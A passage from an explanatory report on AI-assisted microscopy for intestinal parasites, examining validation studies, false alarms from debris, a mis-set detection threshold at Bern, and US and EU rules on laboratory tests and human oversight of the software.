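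Technologists identified 127 organisms with the ordinary microscope and 123 with the software. They found *Dientamoeba* 15 times with the microscope and eight times with the software. However, the software often puts *Dientamoeba* into a joint category with the similar-looking *Endolimax*, and technologists reported that category 15 times with the software and once with the microscope. Pritt is not worried by such differences, because someone re-examines every positive slide. Her reasoning holds as long as the reviewer accepts at least one of the software's flags on each infected slide.

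The laboratory also serially diluted three positive specimens and made six slides at each dilution. When Pritt first presented the study, in a talk, she called the two methods "nearly equivalent", with AI slightly better. For one specimen, technologists found parasites on all six slides down to a dilution of 1:32 by hand and 1:64 with the software. In the later webinar, she said that AI went on finding parasites "long after manual microscopy ceased to identify" them. The abstract supports "nearly equivalent" for the dilutions at which all six slides were positive. At higher dilutions, the software-assisted method had a clearer advantage, and according to the abstract it still found parasites on some slides at 1:2048. The series described in the talk stopped at 1:128, so the two accounts may include different experiments.

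More than half of the 142 specimens were positive, compared with about one in twenty in routine work. Technologists may check flags less closely after rejecting them on dozens of slides in a row than when they keep finding parasites, and this study can't measure that effect.

### Contra Costa and Sonora Quest

Contra Costa County's public health laboratory in California has used the software for both trichrome smears and wet mounts since January 2026. Techcyte (2026) announced the laboratory's validation study ahead of a conference. The study covered 549 cases, each with one slide of each type. Measured against traditional microscopy, accuracy was 97 percent, sensitivity 98 percent and specificity 97 percent.

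Techcyte's announcement doesn't give the number of positive cases, so it is unclear how precise the 98 percent is. It also counts only cases that the system "successfully analyzed" and doesn't give the number of failed scans. It is also unclear whether the percentages describe the software alone or the software with a reviewer. If they describe the software's flags before review, and 3 percent of patients are infected, the laboratory would get about 29 correct positives and 29 false ones out of 1,000 patients. The reviewer would have to reject about half of the flagged cases, and on average fewer than one infected patient would go unflagged.

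Calvin Lung, a senior microbiologist at the laboratory, presented the study and gives his own account in the University of South Florida's *USF doctoral student employs AI in fight against parasites*. A licensed public health microbiologist reviews slides that the software flags as positive, and staff confirm the species by traditional microscopy because the result affects treatment. Neither Lung's account nor the company's describes what staff do with unflagged slides.

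Lung says the laboratory turned to AI because two very experienced parasitologists had left in the previous couple of years, and it needed to keep up its speed and quality without them. AI can replace much of the searching they did, but confirming a species under the microscope still takes some of their expertise. Mathison similarly tells laboratories in his lecture that the software doesn't reduce the need for competence in parasitology. If staff see fewer slides at the microscope and experts are not replaced, confirmation could weaken over time, although in ARUP's experience technologists gain confidence from spending more time on positives.

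Sonora Quest Laboratories, a joint venture of Banner Health and Quest Diagnostics in the western US, also went live in 2026, again according to an announcement by Techcyte. The announcement quotes the laboratory's microbiology manager, John-Michael Krasovic, as saying that results now come faster and staff have time for other duties. It contains no accuracy figures or description of who checks the negatives. Quest had assessed the trichrome software some years earlier, and Bao, Master and colleagues presented the work at a microbiology conference (*Intestinal Protozoa Detection*, 2022). According to Techcyte, technicians using the software found two positives that manual microscopy had missed, out of 135 confirmed positives. That evaluation is some evidence for the method, but it doesn't show how Sonora Quest's own staff use the current version.

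### Patient results from "research use only" software

Techcyte labels its platform "Research Use Only" in the United States, and even the announcement of Sonora Quest's launch carries the phrase. Under FDA labelling rules, the label means that Techcyte doesn't offer the product for diagnosis. Software marketed for diagnosing patients normally needs FDA clearance or approval first, and Carpenter notes that no system of this kind had either in late 2024.

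Laboratories can still use such software as part of a laboratory-developed test, which the laboratory assembles and validates for its own use. The laboratory is then responsible for showing that the test works. Mayo took this route, although Pritt points out that Techcyte, not her laboratory, completed and markets the algorithm. She regards it as a tool within the ova and parasite examination, not a separate test.

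Someone who orders the test may not learn that software is involved. The Mayo Clinic Laboratories catalogue lists the method as "Microscopic" and classifies the stool examination as one that the FDA has cleared, approved or exempted. Its entries for parasite examinations of other specimens include the standard wording for a laboratory-developed test, which the stool entry lacks. Perhaps the stool entry refers to the conventional examination and its commercial stain, with the software as an unlisted aid, but the classification is still hard to reconcile with Pritt's description of the validation.

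In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in its medical device requirements for laboratory-developed tests over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, before the first phase began, and the FDA withdrew it that September. The ruling doesn't exempt companies that sell diagnostic software from those requirements, but it leaves the main decision about whether an AI-assisted parasite test is good enough to the laboratory that runs it.

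### What US law asks of the laboratory

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory testing, set the conditions for that decision. According to *Ova and Parasite Exam*, one laboratory's written procedure, CLIA classes the ova and parasite examination as highly complex, so only qualified staff may perform it. Contra Costa Public Health Laboratory holds state and federal certification for testing at this level.

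When a laboratory buys an FDA-cleared test and follows the instructions, CLIA requires it only to verify that it can match the manufacturer's stated performance. For a laboratory-developed test, the laboratory must establish the performance itself before it reports any patient's result. This includes, where applicable, accuracy, precision, the smallest amount the test can detect, and interference from other substances in the specimen. Mayo's work, which used 142 specimens, repeated runs and dilutions, follows this list closely.

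The regulations don't set a minimum number of slides or a pass mark. A laboratory could therefore validate the software on 50 specimens or 500, and its director would decide whether the result was acceptable. The regulations also don't require separate error rates for the software and the reviewer. A laboratory that validates the two together, as Mayo and ARUP did with trichrome smears, can meet its duty without finding out how often its reviewers reject a real parasite. CLIA requires laboratories to assess the competence of testing staff at least once a year, but it doesn't prescribe a test with deliberately wrong AI output.

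External checks also have a gap. Laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends them specimens whose contents it knows, and they must handle these the same way as patients' specimens. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits many US laboratories, runs such a programme. Mayo enrols in it but can't put CAP's slides through the software, because they are too thick and contain unconcentrated stool. The external test therefore measures how well Mayo's staff read slides without the software, while most patients' smears go through the scanner. Mayo tests its AI screening internally.

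CAP also requires accredited laboratories to perform both parts of the examination. This gives patients some protection if a parasite is missed on one slide, since certain protozoa can appear on both. The protection is weaker if the same kind of software screens both slides, as at ARUP and Contra Costa, than if a person reads one of them.

CLIA's specific rules for parasitology include requirements for reference slides, measuring organisms' size under the microscope, and checking the stain monthly. If software marks a parasite slide negative, these rules don't require a person to examine it on screen or under the microscope. By contrast, federal rules require laboratories to rescreen a share of negative cervical smears.

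In practice, a laboratory can't simply stop using human reviewers. Mayo validated a method in which a technologist looks at the software's images before reporting a result. Reporting negatives without this step would be a different method, and the laboratory would have to establish its performance again. The human check therefore has some legal weight, but only because the laboratory chose to include it. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to search the parts of a slide that the software left unmarked.

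### The European rules

The European Union regulates the software more directly. Its in-vitro diagnostics regulation treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical product in its own right, and an independent body must assess all but the lowest-risk products before sale. Products for research use fall outside the regulation, but a hospital that builds research software into a diagnostic test must meet the regulation's conditions for devices that a health institution makes for itself, including documentation of safety and performance. In time, the hospital will also have to justify why no equivalent product on the market would do.

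The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in diagnostic products that need an independent assessment, and most commercial software for finding parasites would probably qualify. An in-house system may not count as high-risk, because no independent body assesses it.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or override its output. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

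US law has no provision for parasite screening equivalent to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which addresses reviewers' awareness of automation bias. Reviewers who are aware of this bias can still be affected by it, and the Act sets no limit on how often they may wrongly agree with the software. It also doesn't specify what they must look at. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Neither the Act nor US law requires a person to examine a slide the software has called negative, so a laboratory could argue that its staff oversee the system by checking only the flagged images.

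The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers, such as diagnostic devices.

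## Bern: a threshold that hid Schistosoma eggs

In the University of Bern's validation of Techcyte's wet-mount software, the software at first identified only one of five positive samples of *Schistosoma mansoni*, a blood fluke whose eggs leave the body in stool. For the other four samples, it gave no reason to suspect an infection, so even a reviewer who judged every flagged object correctly would have missed it. Büschlen and colleagues traced most of these misses to a single threshold in the software's settings.

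The Bern laboratory had assembled 85 samples with confirmed infections, aiming for at least three per parasite, and 50 samples without parasites. Technologists with more than 20 years' experience had already examined all of these under the microscope. The laboratory also ran a blind comparison of the two methods on all 208 stool samples it received for parasite testing over three months. The microscopists for this part had at least five years' experience. The scanner, a Grundium Ocus 40, photographed the whole coverslip, so an unscanned border, which may have hidden eggs at ARUP, can't explain the misses in Bern.

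### Eggs that scored too low

At first, the software flagged an object as an *S. mansoni* egg only if its confidence score was above 0.92. The Bern team lowered the threshold to 0.7 and ran the software again on the same scans. The software then called four of the five samples positive. On three slides, therefore, the network must have scored objects between 0.7 and 0.92 that the software discarded in the first run.

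A person might well have recognised these objects, because *S. mansoni* eggs have a characteristic spine on one side, visible in the stool images in *Performance evaluation of the AiDx multi-diagnostic automated microscope*. Büschlen and colleagues say that debris often obscures *Schistosoma* eggs, which may be why the eggs scored low. But Bern's technologists take only a quick look at slides without flags.

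The laboratory discovered the problem because it ran samples known to be positive. None of the 208 routine samples contained *Schistosoma* or any other worm, and the only parasites either method reported were protozoa, usually *Blastocystis*. The two methods agreed on 98.1 percent of these samples, but they would have agreed just as often if the software could not detect *Schistosoma* eggs at all. Techcyte still featured this figure prominently when it announced the study.

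Waiting for an infected sample would have been a poor safeguard. Finding no *S. mansoni* in 208 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4 percent, or 12 infected samples a year at Bern's volume. Once it stopped reading every sample twice, the laboratory could have missed most of those infections without noticing. A daily control slide with *Giardia*, like the one at Mayo Clinic, would not have revealed the problem either, because each class of parasite has its own threshold.

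ARUP's software detected all ten samples positive for *S. mansoni*, but ARUP used a scanner from a different manufacturer, Pramana. Mathison and colleagues had set the thresholds for Grundium scanners using labelled images that could come from as few as two specimens per parasite, and they did not use a Grundium for their clinical validation. Bern also used its own filter to concentrate the stool, but the software gave the right result with both this filter and the one Techcyte recommends when Bern compared them on 20 positive and 10 negative samples. The scanner is therefore the more likely cause, although the study didn't test this directly.

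Büschlen and colleagues call the problem "AI model drift". Drift usually means a model gets worse over time, for example because the incoming images change. Nothing in the study suggests the original threshold ever worked well on Bern's scanner. It seems more likely that a threshold chosen on one set of images was wrong for another.

*How to verify and validate a clinical microbiology test* (2024) states that a laboratory must establish a test's reliability where it will use the test. Kirby and Arnaout likewise want each site to verify its own scanner. For AI screening, verification has to include known positives for as many parasites as possible, prepared and scanned on the laboratory's own equipment. ARUP's scans would not have revealed Bern's problem, because they came from a different scanner.

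Techcyte built the lower threshold into version 1.0.1, so later users receive it automatically. However, an update can also introduce a new error after a laboratory has finished its validation. Rerunning the known positives after each update would guard against this.

### How well the new threshold works

Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so the software is now at least as likely to flag *S. mansoni* as before. The number of infections it still misses is much less clear, because the Bern team tested the new threshold partly on the five samples used to choose it. The team also looked at additional slides during the adjustment, but does not say how many or how the software did on them.

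A threshold chosen this way may fit the eggs on a few slides better than it fits eggs in general. If the highest-scoring eggs on three slides score 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.7 detects all three, but it would miss the next patient's eggs if they scored 0.65. The problem is common in diagnostic research. According to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the cutoff that looks best in a small sample often varies by chance, and simulations have shown that choosing it from the data exaggerates the test's accuracy. A fair test would use new *S. mansoni* samples, with the threshold fixed at 0.7 beforehand.

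The same problem affects the study's overall results:

| Reference samples | Threshold 0.92 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| *S. mansoni* samples called positive | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All infected samples called positive | 80 of 85 (94.1%) | 83 of 85 (97.6%) |
| Infected samples given the right parasite name | 71 of 85 (83.5%) | 74 of 85 (87.0%) |
| Uninfected samples called negative | 48 of 50 (96.0%) | 48 of 50 (96.0%) |

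The pass mark in Bern was 95 percent. The software fell one sample short at the original threshold and passed only because the new threshold recovered three *S. mansoni* samples. The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 94.4 to 100 percent for the improved result. The upper limit is too high, because the software still missed two infected samples. An exact calculation gives 91.8 to 99.7 percent, so the true figure could still be below the pass mark.

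An overall percentage is also a poor guide to how well software detects any one parasite. Software that missed all five *S. mansoni* samples and nothing else would have scored 80 out of 85, the same as the real software scored at first. The overall figure depends on the mix of parasites in the panel, and Bern chose that mix for coverage, so it is very different from the mix in its routine samples.

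The software was worse at naming parasites than at detecting them. It gave the wrong name even to the one *S. mansoni* sample that it called positive at 0.92. It correctly named 71 of the 80 infected samples that it called positive at the old threshold and 74 of 83 at the new one, which is 89 percent both times. The rise from 83.5 to 87.0 percent therefore came from detecting more infections. Technologists can correct naming errors on screen.

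The new threshold did not improve the results for *Strongyloides*, which the software detected in two of three samples but never identified correctly. Büschlen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scanner's difficulty in focusing on the larvae. If a larva is too blurred for the network to recognise, the laboratory needs a better scan or a person to examine the sample under a microscope.

Lowering the *S. mansoni* threshold added no false alarms among the 50 uninfected samples to the two that already existed, both for *Blastocystis*. With only 50 samples, the change could still cause false alarms on up to about 6 percent of negative slides. Even that rate would be tolerable, because technologists easily dismissed most of the software's false alarms. Trying a threshold below 0.7 would be reasonable, since the software still missed one of the five infections.

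### Where the two methods disagreed

In the routine samples, both methods found parasites in 25 and neither found any in 179. Of the remaining four, three were positive for *Blastocystis* only with the software and one only under the microscope. Büschlen and colleagues conclude that the software was slightly more sensitive for *Blastocystis*. But if the two methods were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would happen more than 60 percent of the time.

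It is also uncertain whether all three extra findings were real. According to the study's text, new slides confirmed *Blastocystis* in each case, although the organisms were few and partly decayed. In the results table, however, a separate slide prepared the laboratory's usual way was positive for only one of the three. If the other two findings were false, each method found one infection that the other missed.

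Like ARUP's wet-mount study, Bern's doesn't show how often a technologist wrongly dismissed a correct flag.

Bern also diluted two heavily infected samples, one with *Ascaris* and one with *Blastocystis*, and made five slides at each step. Two technologists read the slides, which the laboratory then scanned. Both methods found the parasite on every slide down to a dilution of 1:32. Beyond that, the number of positive slides out of five was:

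| Dilution | *Ascaris*, microscope | *Ascaris*, AI workflow | *Blastocystis*, microscope | *Blastocystis*, AI workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:64 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1:128 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1:256 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1:512 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The AI workflow did not beat the microscopists at any dilution, whereas ARUP's dilution test had favoured the software. Büschlen and colleagues call the workflow's sensitivity "only marginally lower", because they found a statistically significant difference at only one step, *Blastocystis* at 1:256. But five slides per step are enough to detect only a very large difference. Over the four steps in the table, the microscopists found *Blastocystis* on 17 of 20 slides and the AI workflow on 6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand times. For *Ascaris*, the gap was 11 slides to 8, which could easily be chance.

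The test may have been unfair to the software. Bern diluted the stool with fixative, which thins out the debris along with the parasites, and the scanner had trouble focusing on the nearly empty slides. ARUP diluted its samples with uninfected stool, which is closer to a real light infection. Büschlen and colleagues acknowledge that the technologists in Bern may also have recognised the diluted samples and searched them more carefully. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume the software will find light infections better than people in every laboratory.

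### What five samples can show

The software detected four of five *S. mansoni* samples, an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99.5 percent. If the true sensitivity were 28 percent, the software would detect at least four of five samples about once in 40 attempts. The interval also assumes that Bern chose the threshold without looking at the samples, so the real uncertainty is greater.

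Perfect scores on small panels are not much more informative. The table shows how often software with a given true sensitivity would detect every positive sample of one parasite:

| True sensitivity | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

A few known positives are therefore very likely to expose a gross failure such as the original *S. mansoni* threshold, but they often won't show that software misses one infection in five. Bern had three samples for each of 11 parasites, and the software detected all three for ten of them. Its sensitivity is very unlikely to be as low as 80 percent for all ten, but it could easily be that low for one or two.

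Bern could not find samples for five classes, including the lung fluke *Paragonimus* and the Asian blood flukes *Schistosoma japonicum* and *S. mekongi*. After the trouble with *S. mansoni*, it would be unwise to assume that the thresholds for these classes suit Bern's scanner.

A laboratory would need to test 29 positive samples without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the software detects more than 90 percent of infections with one parasite. Doing this for all 28 parasites and groups on Bern's list would take more than 800 samples. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* cites a laboratory standard that recommends at least 50 positive and 50 negative samples for a yes-or-no test. Bern's panel as a whole meets that number, but examining a slide for 28 targets is more like running 28 tests, because each target can be missed or misidentified for different reasons.

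Few laboratories could collect so many samples. Kirby and Arnaout note that a smaller laboratory may see a rare parasite once a year, once a decade or never. Laboratories with the same type of scanner could pool their results, and reference laboratories could send them preserved stool to prepare and scan themselves. Laboratories could also make several slides from each positive sample to help measure how often the software misses eggs from that patient, although they would learn little about how eggs look in other patients.

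For *Schistosoma*, Büschlen and colleagues suggest combining the software with ordinary microscopy when a patient's symptoms or travel history point to an infection. A person then searches the slide whether or not the software has flagged anything, and may find eggs that the threshold hid. One slide may still not be enough. In Barcelona, Rubio Maturana and colleagues scanned ten slides from one lightly infected *S. mansoni* sample, and the software found an egg on only one of them. They recommend considering several slides when a patient's origin or a high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, suggests worms. The laboratory can only do this if the ordering doctor passes on that information.

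## Automated stool analysers and the problem of bubbles and debris

Bern's lower threshold added no false alarms on uninfected samples, but other systems mistake debris for parasites much more often. An automated analyser in Belgium flagged something in more than half of the uninfected stool samples, and a similar machine in Thailand did so in more than a quarter. Reviewers can dismiss these flags, but both machines also prepare and photograph the stool, and reviewers can't find the parasites that never appear in the pictures.

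### Why debris looks like parasites

Stool contains food remains, fungi and the patient's own cells, many of which have the size and shape of a parasite's cyst, egg or larva. CDC's *Artifacts*, a picture guide for laboratories, shows which parasites they resemble. The table summarises the main look-alikes and adds bubbles and fat droplets, which the guide doesn't cover.

| Look-alike | Resembles | How a specialist tells it apart |
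|---|---|---|
| Air bubble | Round cysts, *Blastocystis* | Perfectly round and empty, with a thick dark edge |
| Fat droplet | Round cysts, *Blastocystis* | Shiny and uniform, with no wall or nuclei |
| Yeast | *Giardia* cysts | Often budding, without the nuclei and fibres inside a cyst |
| Pollen grain | *Ascaris* or tapeworm (*Taenia*) eggs | Spines on the outer layer, or no hooks inside |
| Pollen or spore with a lid-like end | Liver fluke eggs | Usually smaller |
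| Plant cell | Worm eggs | Usually much larger |
| Plant hair | Hookworm or *Strongyloides* larvae | Often broken at one end, with a shiny centre and no gullet |
| White blood cell | Amoebae | Often a nucleus with several lobes, where an amoeba has a ring with a dot |

*Fecal Sample Analysis*, a guide for vets from Clinician's Brief, shows air bubbles as dark, round structures. Their edges look dark because air has a much lower refractive index than the surrounding liquid, so light bends sharply at the boundary. This makes a bubble easy to recognise in a sharp picture, but if the bubble is small or slightly blurred, its edge can look like the wall of a cyst.

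A specialist at the microscope can also turn the focus knob. Fat has a higher refractive index than water, so a fat droplet acts like a magnifying glass. Its centre brightens as the focus moves up, whereas a bubble's centre brightens as the focus moves down. Changing the focus on a cyst reveals details at different depths, such as nuclei.

A picture taken at a single focus shows an object's outline and colour but not how it changes as the focus moves, and it can hide internal structures. The CDC shows a pollen grain that looks like a *Taenia* egg at one focal plane and points out that it lacks the egg's hooks. A tapeworm egg is more than 30 micrometres thick, but a typical scanning lens keeps only a few micrometres sharp, so hooks missing from a single picture may lie above or below the sharp layer. Nuclei can be missed in the same way, which matters because specialists count them to distinguish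 the harmless *Entamoeba coli* from *Entamoeba histolytica*, which can cause dysentery.

Digital scans preserve size information well because each pixel has a known size. Clinician's Brief's *Differentiation of Parasites & Pseudoparasites* calls a scale bar or a ruler in the eyepiece invaluable. Size helps distinguish most plant cells from parasite eggs, but not a pollen grain as large as an egg.

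### Training software to ignore debris

ARUP's wet-mount network learned what debris looks like from background examples in 1,778 scans. According to Mathison and colleagues, the network trained on small crops around labelled objects. A crop usually contained other, unlabelled objects, some of which might be parasites, so the training procedure ignored the network's predictions there. People therefore had to find and label background examples deliberately. If the network mistook a bubble for a cyst, training penalised the mistake only in the next round after an expert had labelled the bubble as background. The team also created separate labels for some artefacts, called "anti-classes", which the network learned to treat as background.

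This method works best for debris that has already caused problems. At a new laboratory, the patients' diet, the local pollen, the fixative, the filter or the scanner's colour rendering may be different. ARUP used stool from four continents partly to cover the effects of diet, but no collection includes everything people eat. A network can only score an unfamiliar object by how much it resembles the classes the network was trained on.

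Tests that use only pictures of parasites do not reveal this weakness. In *Automatic recognition of parasitic products in stool examination using object detection approach*, Naing, Boonsang and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 34 kinds of cysts and eggs and reported that 96 percent of its detections were correct. They list bubbles, fat droplets, starch and pollen among the contaminants in stool. To reduce false reports, they recommend smears that are neither too thick nor too thin. But all their test pictures came from the 34 parasite classes, so the 96 percent figure does not measure how often the network would flag something on an uninfected slide.

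### How often software flags debris

In *Development and Validation of a Computer Vision-Based Artificial Intelligence System (FenoParasite)*, Hueda-Zavaleta, Espeche and colleagues (2026) come closest to addressing bubbles directly. Their software, tested in Peru, detects only *Ascaris* and *Giardia*. They set its threshold at 90 percent partly because air bubbles, starch granules and plant fibres can resemble parasites. The software raised one false alarm in 190 samples, for *Giardia*, but they don't report what the object was. They also didn't test a lower threshold, so it is unclear how many bubbles the 90 percent threshold excluded.

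None of these studies counts bubbles separately. The available rates combine every kind of artefact:

| System | Uninfected samples with a false alarm before review |
|---|---|
| Techcyte, Barcelona | 29 of 31 (94%) |
| KU-F40, Belgium | about 103 of 187 (55%) |
| FA280, Thailand | 49 of 178 (28%) |
| Techcyte, ARUP wet mounts | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| FenoParasite, Peru (*Giardia* only) | 1 of 111 (1%) |

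These numbers are weak evidence of which software is best at recognising debris. The Barcelona team deliberately flagged as much as possible, while ARUP ignored flags when there were too few to prompt an examination under the microscope. FenoParasite looks for only two parasites, so it has fewer chances to be wrong than the KU-F40, which looks for 13. If software falsely reports each of 13 parasites in 5 percent of uninfected samples, and these errors are independent, about half of all uninfected samples will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹³).

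The systems also make different mistakes. After ARUP rechecked its results, most of the remaining false positives were protozoa. The software wrongly reported the larger *Entamoeba* species in 10 of the 112 specimens without them and *Blastocystis* in 7 of 110. It wrongly reported each type of worm at most once. The KU-F40 most often misidentified debris as fish tapeworm eggs and *Blastocystis* (10 percent each) and *Strongyloides* larvae (8 percent). Bubbles may account for some of the false *Blastocystis* results, since both are round with a distinct rim, but nobody has sorted these false positives by cause.

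### The KU-F40 in Belgium

Aupaix, Filippin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of KU-F40 automated microscope for parasitology*, tested the KU-F40, a Chinese-made analyser, on 267 stool samples from six Belgian laboratories. A technologist puts stool in a cup, and the machine dilutes and filters it, spreads a small amount on one of four built-in slides and takes 460 pictures. The pictures cover about 20 ordinary microscope fields at high magnification. For comparison, technologists searched the whole coverslip at low magnification and then about 300 fields at high magnification.

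At standard settings, the machine had 86 percent sensitivity and 45 percent specificity. Aupaix and colleagues don't say explicitly whether this was before or after human review, but the figures almost certainly describe the software's own flags. They attribute many of the false positives to debris and add that a person can review them quickly because the report shows the flagged pictures first. Few false positives should remain after this review. The paper doesn't report the resulting specificity, but by the formula given earlier, a reviewer who wrongly accepted 5 percent of the falsely flagged samples would raise it from 45 to about 97 percent.

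The reviewer would have to dismiss many false positives. If 30 of 1,000 patients were infected, the machine would flag about 560 samples, of which only about 26 would come from infected patients. The technologists in the study spent an average of 33 seconds on each sample, including the time to load it. Even if they had spent all of that time reviewing flagged samples, they would have had about a minute for each. The study doesn't report how accurately they worked at this speed.

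Review may also lower sensitivity by more than the reviewer's mistakes would suggest. The 80 infected samples contained 111 parasites, and the machine flagged 69 of the samples but detected only 71 of the parasites (64 percent). Many of the missed parasites were harmless, and the study reports a sensitivity of 95 percent (57 of 60) for samples with a clinically relevant parasite. However, its results for individual species add up to only 54 clinically relevant parasites detected. These can account for at most 54 of the 57 flagged samples, so the machine must have flagged at least three for something else, either a harmless organism or debris. A reviewer who sees only the flags would dismiss the debris and could then report an infected patient as negative.

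Some of the missed parasites were not among the 13 that the software could recognise. It had no class for *Schistosoma mansoni* or *Cyclospora*, and missed three of four *S. mansoni* infections and both *Cyclospora* infections. Users can send the manufacturer pictures of parasites, but the software can recognise them only after a version update.

To find out why the machine missed parasites, the team ran the 80 infected samples again with nearly twice as many pictures. This time the machine detected 93 of the 111 parasites. The team then searched all the pictures for the other 18. Eight were visible but the machine had not flagged them, and ten did not appear in any picture.

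With these settings, a person who checks only the flags could confirm at most 93 parasites, while someone who looks at every picture could find 101. Aupaix and colleagues recommend viewing every picture, and advise against automatically reporting unflagged samples as negative. But the longer run produces 888 pictures per sample. At one second each, viewing them would take about 15 minutes, compared with the 5 minutes the technologists needed at the microscope. Even the standard 460 pictures would take nearly 8 minutes. A quick reader could view several at once, but this work would probably still use up most of the time the analyser saves.

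The team didn't rerun the uninfected samples, so it is unknown whether taking more pictures causes more false alarms. It probably does, because more pictures contain more debris.

Carryover between samples can cause false positives that even a perfect reviewer of individual pictures would miss. In one case, a tapeworm egg stuck to one of the machine's four reusable slides and stayed there through the washing between samples. It then appeared in every fourth sample, making five uninfected samples look positive. The egg was real but came from another patient, so a reviewer could notice the problem only by comparing patients and seeing the same egg in the same position. The manufacturer's recommended cleaning had not prevented this, and the company's technicians had to intervene.

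An earlier study of the KU-F40 in Guangxi, China, found a specificity of 100 percent. Aupaix and colleagues suggest that the Belgian result differed because nearly all the infections in Guangxi were with liver flukes. The mix of infections can't by itself explain the many false alarms in uninfected Belgian samples, but it may have affected what the Guangxi team counted. If the team counted only liver fluke eggs, the two results are almost the same, since the machine's specificity for those eggs in Belgium was 99 percent. Different food debris, or a human check before counting, could also explain the gap.

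### The FA280 in Thailand

The FA280, another Chinese-made analyser, takes about half a gram of stool, dilutes and filters it, and photographs it at several depths. *High-throughput detection of parasites and ova in stool* (Boonyong, Hunnangkul and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a manual concentration method at a hospital in Bangkok. In the manual method, a technologist centrifuges 2 grams of stool with a solvent that removes fat and debris, then examines the sediment under a microscope.

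The first test used 200 fresh samples:

| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual microscopy | 22 | 178 |
| FA280, software alone | 71 | 129 |
| FA280, after a technologist's check | 22 | 178 |

The software agreed with manual microscopy on 151 of 200 samples, or 75.5 percent. Given these totals, it must have called all 22 infected samples positive, along with 49 of the 178 uninfected ones, a false-positive rate of 27.5 percent. The study gives a rate of 32.5 percent, or 65 of 200, but this appears to count surplus reports of individual species, and a sample can have several.

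Most of the errors involved worm eggs. The software reported the liver fluke *Opisthorchis* in 41 samples and *Taenia* in 14, although manual microscopy found neither in any sample. CDC's guide shows pollen and spores that resemble both kinds of egg, but Boonyong and colleagues don't say what the software mistook for eggs.

The same model performed very differently in southern China. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,000 villagers for *Clonorchis*, a liver fluke with very similar eggs, in *Assessment of the application of the FA280* (2025). Of the 900 people who were negative on Kato-Katz smears, the FA280 reported the fluke in only 16, and some of those infections may have been real. The researchers don't say in their methods section whether a person checked the pictures. If nobody did, either the software had improved or the debris in these villagers' stool caused it much less trouble.

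In Bangkok, the technologist's check removed all 49 false alarms and kept all 22 infections. The technologist looked through the uploaded pictures for parasites rather than reviewing only the objects the software had flagged. The software had not reported *Blastocystis* in any sample, but the checked results included it in three, as did manual microscopy. The technologist must therefore have corrected a wrong label or found organisms that the software had not flagged. The 100 percent agreement shows that an experienced person could identify the parasites from the machine's photographs, but not that the software's flags were enough to find them.

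The study also doesn't mention whether the technologist knew the manual results. With only 22 infected samples, a perfect score is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 85 percent.

### Infections that review could not recover

The second test in Bangkok compared the two methods on 800 stool samples preserved in formalin. Manual microscopy found parasites in 468, and the FA280 with a technologist's check found them in 440. The machine therefore missed at least 28 infected samples, or 6 percent of those that manual microscopy found. The number could be higher, because any infection that only the FA280 found would offset a miss in the totals, and the two methods disagreed about worms in 53 samples.

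The contrast with the perfect score on fresh stool may be due to chance. A machine that misses 6 percent of infections would still detect all 22 in the first test about one time in four.

Boonyong and colleagues think the machine missed infections mainly because it used less stool. The manual method started with 2 grams, while the machine used half a gram or less because formalin had diluted the preserved samples. For example, if the manual slide contained an average of four randomly scattered eggs and the machine's smaller sample contained an average of one, the manual slide would have no eggs about 2 percent of the time, and the machine's sample would have none 37 percent of the time. The microscopists had seen only a few eggs in some of the *Ascaris* or whipworm samples that the machine missed.

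Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The FA280 detected *Clonorchis* in all 16 people with the highest egg counts, but in only 8 of the 12 who had a single egg across two Kato-Katz smears. Overall, the FA280 did no worse than the two smears, which together contained less than a tenth of a gram of stool. Each method found 100 infections, including 16 that the other missed.

The Bangkok study didn't test the explanation. The solvent in the manual method also clears away debris that can hide eggs, so the methods differed in more than the amount of stool. The technologist may also have overlooked eggs on the screen. Boonyong and colleagues warn that parasites can look different in the machine's pictures than under a microscope, and advise technicians to train on digital images first.

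The machine stores its pictures, so a specialist could examine those from samples that were positive only by manual microscopy, as the Belgian team did with its own misses. If eggs were visible in the pictures, the technologist had overlooked them, and better training or a second reader could help. If no eggs were visible, the laboratory would have to use more stool, take more pictures or prepare the sample differently.

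## Kenya: manual reading, AI alone and AI checked by an expert

At a rural hospital in Kenya, von Bahr and colleagues compared three readings of the same 704 Kato-Katz smears from schoolchildren: ordinary microscopy, the software's result alone, and the software's finds after an expert had judged them. The expert saw only small images of the objects the software had picked out, whereas the technologist in Bangkok who removed the FA280's false alarms could look through all of the machine's pictures. Expert-verified AI found the most infections, ten more than the software alone. However, the expert also helped decide which smears counted as infected, so the study's design guaranteed part of that result.

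### How the team read each smear

Technicians made one smear from each stool sample. Felix Kinyua, an experienced laboratory technologist, read it under a microscope within five minutes, before the glycerol could break down the hookworm eggs. A colleague then photographed the whole smear with a portable scanner.

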